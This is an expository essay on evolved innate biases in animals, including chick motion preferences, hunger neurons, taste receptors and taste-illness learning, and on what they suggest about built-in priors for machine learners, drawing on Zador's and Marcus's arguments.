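# Evolved innate biases as a model for designing artificial learners

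## What an innate bias is and where a learner can have one

An innate bias is a tendency to perceive, want, do or learn something that is present without the relevant experience. Animals get their innate biases from evolution. Artificial learners also start with tendencies, which come from their designers, and researchers disagree about how far designers should imitate the biases of animals. Researchers are interested in the question partly because machines often need far more examples than a young animal does. According to Zador's *A critique of pure learning* (2019), one system that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for about four months to get as many.

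The domestic chick is a convenient animal for studying innate biases. For *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) hatched 765 chicks in total darkness. A few hours later, they tested each chick once in a runway with a computer screen at either end. Each screen showed thirteen points of light. On one screen the points moved like the joints of a walking hen, while on the other they turned together as a rigid object or moved at random. Over six minutes, the chicks spent more time near the screen with the hen pattern, although they had seen nothing before the test.

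The chicks were attracted to more than hens. When the experimenters shifted each point by a centimetre, every point kept its own path but the figure no longer resembled any animal. Chicks approached it as readily as the intact hen. They approached a walking cat, a predator, just as readily. Vallortigara and colleagues concluded that chicks favour semi-rigid motion, in which some points keep a fixed distance from each other (two points on one leg, say) while their distance from other points changes. Vertebrates move this way, and the vertebrate nearest to a new chick is usually its mother. The chick then learns to recognise her in particular through imprinting, a rapid form of learning in which a young bird becomes attached to an object it sees early in life. A bird can also imprint on the wrong object. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) gives the example of goslings that first saw the zoologist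 Konrad Lorenz and imprinted on his boots.

The definition rules out only relevant experience. Before the test, each chick walked on a treadmill in the dark for half an hour, because earlier work had found that such biases fail to develop without motor activity. This experience could not have taught the chicks how animals move. A bias can also be present at birth without being entirely innate. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) reviews work showing that ducklings hatch with a preference for the calls of their own species partly because they hear their own calls inside the egg. Conversely, an innate behavior can appear after birth. Deer mice dig burrows of a shape typical of their species, and according to Zador, pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

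Machine learning uses a wider term, prior or inductive bias, for whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions over others before it has seen the data. Zador illustrates why every learner needs one with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but a polynomial with five adjustable coefficients can pass through all four numbers and continue with 42 or any other number. The data cannot rule out these continuations, so a learner needs a prior, such as a preference for straight lines, to choose 10. Priors can come from innate biases, a designer's choices or earlier learning, as when what an animal learned last summer serves as a prior this summer.

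Innate biases arise from two nested processes of improvement. The inner loop is learning within one lifetime or training run. The outer loop is selection across lifetimes, which sets the learner's starting point. It selects for fitness, which is reproductive success in nature and a score chosen by the designer in a machine. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes this as a procedure. A set of parameters φ, analogous to the genome, fixes the agent's architecture and starting state. The agent then learns from its environment, a fitness function scores it at the end of its life, and the outer loop adjusts φ. The outer loop is very slow because each lifetime gives it only one data point.

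Zador uses two imaginary species to explain why selection would favor competence at birth. One performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while the other performs at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If their adult levels are equal, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when it raises the adult level. Evolution can give a fruit-eating animal a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the local groves are.

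Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learners that act. At each step, the learner takes an action in its current state, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which it adjusts to maximize the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number below one that makes distant rewards count for less. Many methods also learn a value function V(s), which estimates this total for a learner starting in state s. A path that leads to a berry bush comes to have a high value even though the path itself provides no food. The learner works out values from experience, but the rewards it starts from have to come from elsewhere. A primary reward is a signal that the learner seeks without having learned to, such as sweetness.

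### Four places for a bias

Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and the quantities those rules work to reduce, as well as its anatomy, as *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) notes. An innate bias can therefore be in any of four places.

A learner can have an innate bias in its wiring, which is called its architecture in a machine. When rat pups first explore an open space outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus immediately begin to form a map, each firing when the pup is in a particular spot. The pups learn the particular map, but the readiness to make maps is innate. Zador's machine example is the convolutional network, which processes images. If every one of N units connects to every other, there are about N² connection strengths to learn. A convolutional network instead connects each unit to a small patch of the image and reuses the same strengths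 across all patches, so it can detect a shape anywhere after learning to detect it in one corner. This wiring builds in the assumption that things look the same wherever they appear, which is broadly true of the visual world.

An innate bias can lie in a network's initial connection strengths, which can differ even between networks with identical wiring. Bumblebees that have never seen a flower tend to prefer violet to blue, and Raine and Chittka (2007), in *The Adaptive Significance of Sensory Bias in a Foraging Context*, suspected that this preference helps them forage. They raised nine colonies in the dark, tested 101 bees on artificial flowers that held no nectar, and then moved the colonies to the countryside near Würzburg, where violet flowers produced 2.3 times as much sugar as blue ones. The colony with the strongest violet bias brought home 41% more nectar than the colony with the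 weakest. This is a correlation over nine colonies and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), although differences in body size did not account for it. The link to connection strengths is a conjecture. Raine and Chittka think evolution can change the synapses behind a colour preference more easily than it can retune the pigments in the eye.

Artificial networks usually start with random connection strengths. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes a simulation that keeps evolution and learning as separate steps. The evolved networks learned about ten times faster but showed no advantage in performance before training, so a test of their behaviour before training alone would have missed this bias.

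A bias can also lie in a learner's rewards and drives. Sweetness is a primary reward for many animals, and hunger is a drive, a motivating signal that grows as an internal state moves away from its set point, the value the drive helps restore. Such a signal can replace much calculation. In a mathematical model in *Trust your gut* (Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018), a forager that based its decisions only on its current energy reserves often did almost as well as one that made the best possible use of all its experience. For machines, Dupoux and colleagues list several rewards generated inside the agent, including one for prediction errors. An agent with this reward seeks out situations where its predictions fail, so it explores without being told where to look.

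A learner can also have a bias in its rules of learning, which can make some associations easier to learn than others. Rats readily connect a taste with sickness and a sight or sound with an electric shock, but they are poor at connecting a taste with a shock or a sight or sound with sickness. Versace and Vallortigara describe an experiment in which Dunlap and Stephens changed such a bias in fruit flies. They paired a bad taste with either a colour or an odour over dozens of generations, and found that how reliable each cue had been for the flies' ancestors shaped what their descendants learned well. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) points out that evolution also determines what an animal cannot learn, so scientists who train animals know that they must fit the task to the species. A rough machine counterpart is prioritised experience replay, in which an agent rehearses past events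 more often the more they surprised it. It favours surprising events of every kind, whereas the rat's bias favours particular pairings of cue and consequence.

Researchers can rarely tell from behaviour alone where a bias is located. The chick's attraction to animal motion, for example, could come from wiring, connection strengths or both.

### What a prior buys and what it costs

Suppose that a forager wants to know how often sweet plants are nourishing. It can represent its starting belief as a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. After s successes and f failures its estimate is

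(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

The numbers a and b thus act like successes and failures that the forager has already counted. Beta(18,2) represents the belief of an animal whose ancestors lived among nourishing sweet plants. Its starting estimate is 0.90, and it counts as much as twenty observed trials. Beta(1,1) is flat, meaning that every rate is equally likely, and its starting estimate is 0.50. The table compares the two in a world where the animal's belief is right and in one where it is wrong. The rows on trials needed assume that successes occur at exactly the true rate.

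| | Starting from Beta(18,2) | Starting from Beta(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| True rate 0.9: estimate after 9 successes in 10 trials | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| True rate 0.9: trials needed to come within 0.05 | 0 | 14 |
| True rate 0.3: estimate after 6 successes in 20 trials | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| True rate 0.3: trials needed to come within 0.05 | 220 | 6 |

The right prior saves fourteen trials and protects against bad luck. If the first plant happens to be worthless, the flat forager's estimate falls to 0.33 and it may give up on sweet plants for good, while the informed forager's estimate falls only to 0.86. Unlearning the wrong prior takes more than two hundred trials. With that prior, a forager that keeps eating while its estimate exceeds one half would stop only at about the fortieth plant. Biologists call it mismatch when an evolved bias operates in an environment unlike the one in which it was selected.

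Bayesian models of this kind often match what animals do, according to a review by Valone (2024), *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals*. Animals are not known to represent Beta distributions, however. *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* (Wang, Vasas and colleagues, 2024) reports a close parallel in chicks. Newly hatched chicks spent a day with one coloured disc moving across a screen, then chose between that disc and others. Chicks exposed to red preferred it to orange and yellow. Chicks exposed to yellow showed hardly any preference after one day, but a clear one after five. Untrained chicks already favoured red over yellow, by 65% to 35%. A model that begins with this innate preference and updates it with each exposure reproduced most of the difference between the red and yellow groups, although it fitted the one-day yellow group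 poorly.

Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain the choice of red, although wild hens are mostly brown and yellow. The probability that an object of a given colour is the mother depends on how common that colour is elsewhere. Red is a better cue than brown or yellow because a hen has it on her head and it is rare elsewhere, while brown and yellow are everywhere in soil and vegetation.

Unlearning can be much quicker than in the table. In *Colour preference and foraging constancy in the Asian giant honeybee Apis dorsata*, a little experience reversed the bees' colour preference. Raine and Chittka report that bumblebees also replace their colour preference quickly, but that experienced bees return to it when different flowers are about equally rewarding.

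The strength of a bias is therefore separate from its content. *How to Shift Bias* treats instinct as strongly biased learning and ordinary learning as weakly biased learning, two ends of one scale. A forager with a Beta(1800,200) prior also starts with an estimate of 0.90, but after six successes in twenty trials its estimate has moved only to 0.89. To an observer, an animal with that prior would seem to act on instinct.

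Researchers hold four broad views on how much innate bias an artificial learner should have. Zador would give networks brain-like wiring generated from compact rules, since a genome is far too small to list a brain's connections one by one. Others would copy animals' drives and leave knowledge to be learned. Dupoux and colleagues would search for priors by running an outer loop over many simulated lifetimes and keeping the starting points from which agents learn best. The fourth view is to build in as little as possible and rely on general learning, using data and computing power in place of evolution.

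## How hunger and taste guide what animals learn

Hunger and taste are among the best-understood biases in an animal's drives and rewards. An animal has to learn where food is and how to get it, but it does not have to learn to want food when its energy runs low or to like sweetness. Most of what biologists know about how these biases work comes from mice, in which they can record from one kind of brain cell at a time and switch it on and off.

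### From low energy to the search for food

When a mouse goes without food, its stomach releases more of the hormone ghrelin and its fat tissue releases less leptin, a hormone whose level normally reflects how much fat the body has stored. Both changes affect AgRP neurons (named for the agouti-related protein they release) in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate bodily states such as temperature and thirst. Ghrelin excites these neurons. They also become more active when fasting lowers leptin and insulin, which inhibit them, according to the review *Obesity*. AgRP activity starts to rise about half a minute after an injection of ghrelin, while leptin takes hours to have an effect.

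Active AgRP neurons make a mouse look for food and eat it. *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier experiments in which activating these cells made mice forage and work for food, and made even full mice eat voraciously. According to *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, activation also makes mice explore an unfamiliar object more, and the effects on feeding and exploration are correlated across mice.

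Adult mice that lose their AgRP neurons stop eating and starve, but *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, a review, reports that mice that lose them as newborns grow up to eat almost normally. Some of the cells' connections to other brain regions form only about a week after birth, so a developing brain may still be able to compensate for the loss. The drive to eat seems able to develop without the cells that normally produce it.

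### Two ways in which hunger can teach

Hunger could affect learning by being unpleasant, so that animals repeat whatever makes it stop, or by making food more rewarding. Betley and colleagues tested the first possibility in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015). They switched AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, on or off in mice while the animals ate a flavoured gel without calories or were in one part of a chamber. The mice came to avoid flavours and places they had experienced while the neurons were active, and to prefer those they had experienced while the neurons were silenced. The gel provided no energy, so the mice must have learned from the change in neural activity alone. Activating neurons that promote thirst also taught mice to avoid the associated flavours or places.

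These results fit the idea of a homeostatic reward, which *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) defines as the fall in a drive. In the simplest version of this idea, AgRP activity would rise as the body used up energy and fall as food replaced it.

Chen and colleagues found that AgRP neurons, which track hunger, respond to food before the animal eats it. They gave these neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre in awake mice. When mice that had fasted overnight received a pellet of chow, AgRP activity fell by 37% within five minutes. On average, 96% of the fall occurred before the first bite. The table shows how the response depended on what the mouse detected and whether it was hungry.

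| What the mouse received | State of the mouse | Change in AgRP signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber stopper the size of a pellet | Fasted | +5% |
| Chow | Fasted | −37% |
| Chow | Fed | −5%, no different from an inedible object |
| Peanut butter | Fasted | −54% |
| Peanut butter | Fed | −24% |
| Peanut butter that it could see and smell but not reach | Fasted | −39% after two minutes |
| Hidden peanut butter that it could only smell | Fasted | −12% after one minute, back to the starting level within eight |

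Chen and colleagues interpret the fall as a forecast of the coming meal's effect, which seems to depend on how rich and accessible the food is and how much the mouse needs it. If the experimenters took the chow away after two minutes, AgRP activity climbed back, but this took more than ten times as long as the fall. Electrical recordings in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* also showed changes within minutes or even seconds of feeding and food cues, so the result does not depend on the optical method.

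The forecast seems to be partly innate and partly learned. Mice responded to chocolate on their first encounter, though they had never eaten it, and by the fourth they responded more than twice as fast. The first-trial response to chow is weaker evidence of innateness, since laboratory mice eat chow all their lives.

This early fall is puzzling because the hunger neurons become less active just before the animal eats. Zachary Knight, who led the work, concluded that the circuit mainly controls the discovery of food. He told UCSF (2015) that drugs targeting it might influence "the decision to go to the grocery store" and have less effect on the next bite. Yet activating the same cells makes mice eat. Chen and colleagues considered whether a minority of AgRP neurons might stay active during meals, but they found the same fall in the connections that experiments had most strongly implicated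 in feeding. They also suggested that mice learn to eat the food they find because the unpleasant state returns if they don't.

A later experiment supports the idea that hunger makes food more rewarding. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers stimulated AgRP neurons in mice before food was available, then measured how much the mice liked the food they received. After a single pairing, the mice overate that food when they encountered it again. Free access to the paired food removed this extra appetite, but access to a different food did not. Some effect of hunger therefore outlasts the firing of AgRP neurons. Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019), in *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, attribute this lasting effect to neuropeptide Y (NPY), a signalling molecule that the same neurons release.

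The experiments seem to conflict, since activating AgRP neurons teaches avoidance in one and preference in the other. The difference may be whether food follows. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a mechanism. The researchers measured dopamine, a chemical involved in reward and motivation, in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region. Activating AgRP neurons did not raise the general level of dopamine when no food was present, but it increased the burst of dopamine after chow was presented. It reduced the response to cocaine, so it did not make every reward more potent. Silencing AgRP neurons in hungry mice greatly reduced the dopamine response to food.

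Bacharach and colleagues then tested whether the dopamine mattered for eating. When they suppressed dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food arrived, mice ate less over the next half hour, but suppressing the neurons between the tenth and fifteenth minutes had no effect. When they suppressed the neurons only as mice approached food, the mice approached just as often but ate less. On this account, hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes eating more rewarding. The study is a preprint and relies largely on artificial stimulation, but its account explains both earlier findings.

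Hunger's influence on learning appears to be specific too. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* reports that mice that had lost most of their AgRP neurons as newborns did worse on two tests of memory for food locations. They performed normally in a water maze, where mice learn to find a platform, and in a test of learned fear. However, these results do not separate memory from motivation, because a mouse that cares less about food has less reason to learn where it is.

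### Taste as a stand-in for nourishment

Hunger makes an animal look for food, but the animal also needs to judge what it finds before swallowing it. Taste lets it do this quickly, using a few kinds of receptor. In mammals, the sweet receptor combines two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, and responds to sugars. The umami receptor combines T1R1 with the same T1R3 and responds to amino acids, the components of protein. Bitter taste relies on a separate family, the T2Rs, of which humans have about twenty-five. These respond to a wide range of chemicals, including many plant poisons.

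Newborn babies react to tastes before they have any experience of food. In the 1970s the physiologist Jacob Steiner put drops of sweet and bitter solutions on the tongues of babies who had not yet been fed. The sweet drops relaxed their faces and made them suck, while the bitter drops made them gape as if to expel the liquid. Babies born without most of the forebrain made similar faces, which suggests that the brainstem can produce the reaction by itself.

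An experiment by Ken Mueller and colleagues in 2005 showed that the reaction to a taste depends closely on which cell detects it. They engineered mice with a bitter receptor in the taste cells that normally detect sweetness. The mice were attracted to the chemical this receptor detects, which tastes bitter to humans. Since neither the chemical nor the mice's experience of it had changed, the attraction must have come from the connection between sweet-sensing cells and the brain, which evolution had already set up.

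Evolution can therefore change what an animal likes by changing the detector. Cats show no interest in sugar, and in 2005 Xia Li and colleagues traced this to the gene for T1R2. The cat version has lost a stretch of 247 DNA letters and no longer produces a working protein. The researchers found the same damage in tigers and cheetahs. A plausible explanation is that the gene was little use to animals that ate almost only meat, so selection did not remove the mutations that broke it.

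Hummingbirds regained the ability to taste sweetness, which the ancestors of birds had lost along with the T1R2 gene. They live largely on nectar and clearly prefer sugar. In 2014, Maude Baldwin and colleagues reported how hummingbirds detect it. The researchers produced taste receptors from chickens, swifts and hummingbirds in cultured cells and tested their responses to different substances. The chicken and swift versions of T1R1 and T1R3 responded to amino acids, as an umami receptor should, while the hummingbird version responded to sugars. Changes to this existing receptor had let hummingbirds taste sugar without restoring T1R2.

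Sweetness is a proxy, an easily sensed cue that stands in for what selection favours. A proxy is useful to the extent that it reliably accompanies what it stands for. Ripe fruit contains both sugar and energy, but an artificially sweetened drink tastes sweet without supplying the calories. Even sugar becomes a poor guide to how much to eat where food is plentiful. The peanut butter result shows one way a rich food can affect an animal that doesn't need energy, since the peanut butter quieted the hunger neurons of mice that had free access to food.

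### How the gut checks the tongue

Besides taste, animals learn from a second signal, produced by nutrients in the gut. It arrives after the animal has swallowed the food and can change how much it likes the flavour next time. Anthony Sclafani and Jeffrey Nissenbaum demonstrated this in the 1980s with rats that drank cherry-flavoured water on some days and grape-flavoured water on others. When the rats drank one flavour, a tube delivered a starchy carbohydrate straight into the stomach. When they drank the other, the tube delivered water. The rats could not taste the infusions in the usual way, but they came to strongly prefer the flavour paired with the carbohydrate.

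In a 2008 experiment, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues used mice that could not taste sweetness because they lacked TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to pass on sweet, umami and bitter signals. At first, the mice did not prefer sugar water to plain water. After training sessions in which sugar water came from one side of the cage and plain water from the other, they preferred the side where they had received sugar. They did not form this preference with sucralose, a sweetener without calories. The sugar also raised dopamine in their brains. Nutrients can therefore act as a primary reward without any sweet taste.

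Ordinary mice can use signals from the gut to correct a preference based on taste. Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues (2020) let mice choose between a sugar solution and an artificial sweetener for two days. At first the mice drank about equally from both bottles, but they gradually switched almost entirely to sugar. The researchers traced the preference to signals from the gut to the brainstem through the vagus nerve. When they blocked the brainstem neurons that receive these signals, mice did not develop the preference. These mice could still taste that both solutions were sweet, so taste alone was not enough to teach them which bottle contained energy.

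Signals from the mouth and gut complement each other. Taste is immediate, so it helps an animal decide whether to swallow, but it can be misleading, as with artificial sweetener. Signals from the gut are a better guide to what a meal contains, but they arrive only after the animal has eaten. The animal learns to associate these later signals with the flavour that came before them. Otherwise, it would have to sample every sweet thing afresh to find out whether it was nourishing.

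AgRP neurons show a similar pattern. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) distinguishes a quick drop in their activity after the sight and smell of food from a slower, lasting drop that depends on calories. A gel or the sight of peanut butter may reduce the activity for a while, but calories in the gut keep it low.

The gut signal is also only a proxy for usable fuel. Sclafani's laboratory later found that mice can learn to prefer a flavour paired with a relative of glucose that the body absorbs but cannot use as fuel. The gut seems to sense glucose partly through the transporter that carries it across the gut wall, and this modified sugar uses the same transporter. Two imperfect signals still give better guidance than one, unless the same substance triggers both without providing fuel.

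### Which cues rats connect with illness

So far, the innate bias has been in what counts as good or bad, while the learning itself could follow a general rule. A 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling suggested that evolution had shaped the rule as well. They gave thirsty rats flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also set off a flash of light and a click. Some rats were then made ill with X-rays or lithium chloride, and others received electric shocks to the feet. The researchers later tested the rats with the flavour alone, and separately with the light and click together.

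Rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but kept drinking plain water when licking produced the light and click. Rats that had received shocks did the reverse. All the rats had encountered both kinds of cue, so neither cue was too faint to notice. Many psychologists took the result as evidence for the learning bias described earlier. Such a bias would make sense in nature, where taste is usually more useful for identifying spoiled food than for detecting an attacking predator.

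In *Sinking In* (2020), Heyes, Chater and Dwyer argue that this interpretation is wrong. They divide the mind into peripheral processes, such as perception, attention, motivation and the control of movement, and central processes, which store associations and draw inferences from them. They think evolution has specialised the peripheral processes, which they compare to a computer's scanner and printer, but has left the central learning processes largely unchanged.

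Heyes and colleagues base their case partly on later experiments with rats. Rats do learn to avoid a flavour paired with shock if the shock comes after a longer interval. They can also learn that sights or places predict illness, but researchers can miss this if they measure only how much the rats drink, because a rat may instead move less or stay away from the place where the cue appears. Heyes and colleagues therefore think the original experiment underestimated what the animals knew.

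Experiments on rats compared injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, with injections of strong salt solution, which causes pain. When either was paired with a pleasant flavour, the rats learned equally quickly to drink less of the flavoured liquid. But when they met the flavour again, the rats made faces that indicate disgust if it had been paired with nausea, and froze if it had been paired with pain. Cues other than flavours produced the same two reactions. The proposed explanation is that rats use the same learning process for different cues, and that evolution has specialised the behaviour that follows from expecting illness or pain.

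Fruit flies provide evidence that selection can change how quickly animals learn. In one experiment, flies encountered the smell and taste of orange or pineapple together with bitter quinine, and then chose where to lay their eggs. The researchers raised the next generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been paired with quinine. After 45 generations, the flies learned to associate fruit flavours with quinine more quickly, including those of tomato and apple, which their ancestors had not encountered in the experiment. They might have evolved a better way to form associations, or they might have become better at detecting quinine.

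Dunlap and Stephens's experiment, in which a cue's reliability shaped what later generations learned well, has the same ambiguity. Flies whose ancestors could rely on colour may simply pay more attention to it. Heyes and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish the explanations. For many generations, colour would predict quinine but not temperature, while flavour would predict temperature but not quinine. Greater attention should make flies better at learning about each cue, whatever it predicts. If flies improved only at the pairings that had been reliable, the learning process itself must have changed.

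Heyes and colleagues apply the same argument to fear. People fear snakes more often than electrical sockets, so some psychologists have proposed that people are innately ready to associate snakes with danger. They point out that the heart rates of infants aged six to nine months drop more when the infants watch snakes than when they watch elephants. Such a drop indicates attention, whereas fear normally raises heart rate. Experiments with adults have rarely found faster learning about snakes than about harmless objects. People have more opportunity to learn about a cue that attracts their attention, even if the learning rule is the same for everything.

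Heyes and colleagues acknowledge that the rat experiments do not prove that central processes are unspecialised. The original interpretation also remains open because showing that rats can learn an association does not show that they learn it as easily as another, and the 1966 result was about ease. The comparison of nausea with pain is less decisive than it looks, since the salt injection causes pain inside the body, and a rat might connect internal pain with food more readily than it would a shock to the feet.

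Results from very young animals are harder to explain through past experience. Gary Gemberling and Michael Domjan reported in 1982 that one-day-old rats learned to avoid a taste that preceded illness and a texture that preceded shock, but not a taste that preceded shock or a texture that preceded illness. Attention to taste cannot by itself explain this pattern, because it should help rats link taste with shock as well as with illness. A difference in how rats express what they have learned might still explain it.

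In 1966, Garcia's group also found that rats could learn to avoid a taste even when illness followed more than an hour later. In most conditioning experiments, a delay of minutes is enough to prevent learning. The difference may reflect a special rule for taste and illness. A more general explanation is that a caged rat usually encounters few other tastes during that hour, so it has few alternatives to blame.

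The evidence therefore supports an innate bias toward learning about some dangers more than others in rats, but it doesn't establish where that bias lies. If Heyes and colleagues are right, someone designing a learner could reproduce much of the effect with a general learning rule and the right sensors, attention and built-in reactions. Under Garcia's interpretation, the designer would also have to make some pairings of cue and consequence easier to learn than others.

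### What evolution provides and what learning adds

In feeding, evolution provides the detectors and the first rewards. A mouse inherits cells that respond to low energy, receptors that make sugar attractive, and gut sensors that can reinforce a preference for a flavour. These are general enough to work in a forest or a barn. The mouse has to learn which berries are sweet, which are nourishing, and which path leads to them.

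Even the appeal of a food depends partly on learning. In experiments by Bacharach and colleagues, chocolate-flavoured pellets that were new to mice produced only a modest dopamine response, even when AgRP neurons were active. The response became much larger after the mice had eaten the pellets. Hunger increased the value of food the mice knew, but they first had to learn that the pellets were worth eating.

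Learning can also affect when hunger drives an animal to eat. According to *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, situations an animal experienced while hungry can later make it eat when it doesn't need energy, and signs of danger can suppress its appetite when it needs to eat.

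## The case for building in starting structure

Hunger and taste explain much of what an animal seeks. Many young animals can also walk, hunt or hide before any reward has taught them how. The neuroscientist Zador attributes these abilities to inherited wiring and argues that artificial networks should start with something similar. He bases this argument on observations of newborn animals and a calculation about the size of the genome.

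### Zador's argument from the genome

Zador starts with how little time some animals have to learn. A spider can hunt from birth, a colt walks within hours, and a squirrel can jump between trees within months. Because no one gives these animals labelled examples, some researchers have proposed that animals have a powerful form of unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Zador accepts that such learning may contribute, but he thinks a few hours of experience are too little to explain a colt's first steps. He concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than clever ways of learning, although humans spend an unusually long time learning.

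Zador thinks inherited behaviours depend on the wiring of the newborn brain, by which he means both the pattern of connections and their strengths. Inherited wiring can also prepare an animal to learn. For instance, monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight, but they still have to learn to recognise individuals.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has ample room for a complete list of the connections between the worm's neurons. The worm has only 302 neurons, so recording whether each one connects to each of the others takes about 302², or 91,000, bits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a paper Zador co-wrote, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the genome can hold about 200 million bits.

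The human genome does not. According to Zador's figures, a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, for a total of 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying the neuron at the end of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37, bits. A list of all the connections would therefore need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. DNA uses four letters, so each carries at most two bits, and the whole genome can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits. The list would be about 600,000 times too long even if the genome contained nothing else. (Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly above what his figures imply.)

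The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck. A very short rule can wire a network of any size. For example, connecting every neuron to its four nearest neighbours produces a grid. Other rules can use chemical markers on cell surfaces, which help growing nerve fibres find their targets. Brains also seem to reuse circuits. The wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex.

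Zador suggests that the genome's limited capacity may even improve the wiring rules it encodes. A network with too many adjustable strengths can fit its training examples perfectly and fail on new ones, just as a polynomial can fit 2, 4, 6, 8 exactly and then give 42 as the next number. A small genome has no room for such detail, so the wiring patterns that survive are likely to work in new situations too. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than forty times the size of ours. Since evolution can produce much larger genomes, he thinks the small size of ours might be an advantage. The lungfish is weak support for this, because much of its extra DNA is repeated sequences that add little information.

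The calculation strongly suggests that the human genome relies on rules. It does not show that those rules help with tasks they were not selected for, and the value of Zador's proposal for machines depends largely on whether they do.

Zador recommends that designers look for better wiring patterns, and his main example of success is the convolutional network. Engineers already use networks trained on one task as the starting point for another, a method called transfer learning. Transfer learning usually copies most of the connection strengths, whereas an animal inherits only what fits in its genome.

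Zador also answers the objection that aircraft fly well without imitating birds. He replies that a plane is faster than a bird but cannot dive into water to catch a fish. He thinks people want machines with the particular abilities humans have, and that such machines will need a brain-like design. This assumes that no other design could produce those abilities, and the comparison with aircraft cannot show whether that is true.

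### Marcus's case for innate machinery

The psychologist Gary Marcus makes a broader case, which extends to innate concepts such as objects and causes. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing information, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting connection strengths after a reward. Marcus argues that even famous examples of learning from scratch start with far more than this.

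Marcus's test case is a set of game-playing programs from the company DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and its successor AlphaZero also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. Marcus replies that its programmers supplied the rules, the layout of the board and convolutional layers suited to Go. He adds that they also supplied tree search, a procedure that explores possible moves and replies and keeps statistics on how they turn out.

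An earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games had neither built-in rules nor tree search. Marcus suspected it would have failed at Go, though he had no test to cite. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned for itself to predict the effects of moves and reached about the same level as AlphaZero. But it still used tree search, so its success counts against only part of Marcus's argument.

Marcus proposes ten candidates for the innate machinery of a generally intelligent system. They include representations of objects, causes, places and paths, as well as an ability to weigh costs against benefits. Another is the ability to apply one rule to anything that fills a given role, as when a child who has learned to add "-ed" to verbs adds it to a new one. Marcus took some of the candidates from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose work suggests that infants have knowledge of objects,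 agents, number and geometry. When he presented the list in a 2017 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun's own early work on convolutional networks began from the premise that built-in knowledge of a task helps a network generalise.

Marcus also questions the aim of building in as little as possible. A young ibex on a cliff is unlikely to survive many mistakes, so it may be better off with a few well-chosen priors than with a more flexible brain that has to learn by trial and error. Similarly, a robot could leave the factory able to walk and then adjust its gait with experience.

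Marcus acknowledged that he did not know which innate machinery would help across many kinds of task, because to his knowledge no one had searched for it systematically. AlphaZero's programmers, for example, fitted it to one game on one size of board, and Marcus thought it might need retraining from scratch if the board changed.

### Weak biases that work together

Newborn animals may provide clues about which starting structure is useful. In 2018, Elisabetta Versace, Antone Martinho-Truswell, Alex Kacelnik and Giorgio Vallortigara recommended precocial species as a model for AI. The young of these species, which include chickens, move about on their own soon after birth or hatching. They have to act before they have had much chance to learn, so researchers can observe the priors that guide their learning.

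Ducklings, for example, can learn a relation between objects from one brief experience. Martinho-Truswell and Kacelnik found that ducklings that first followed two identical objects later preferred a new pair of identical objects to a mismatched pair. Versace and her co-authors proposed that suitable priors could likewise help machines cope with unfamiliar tasks and surroundings.

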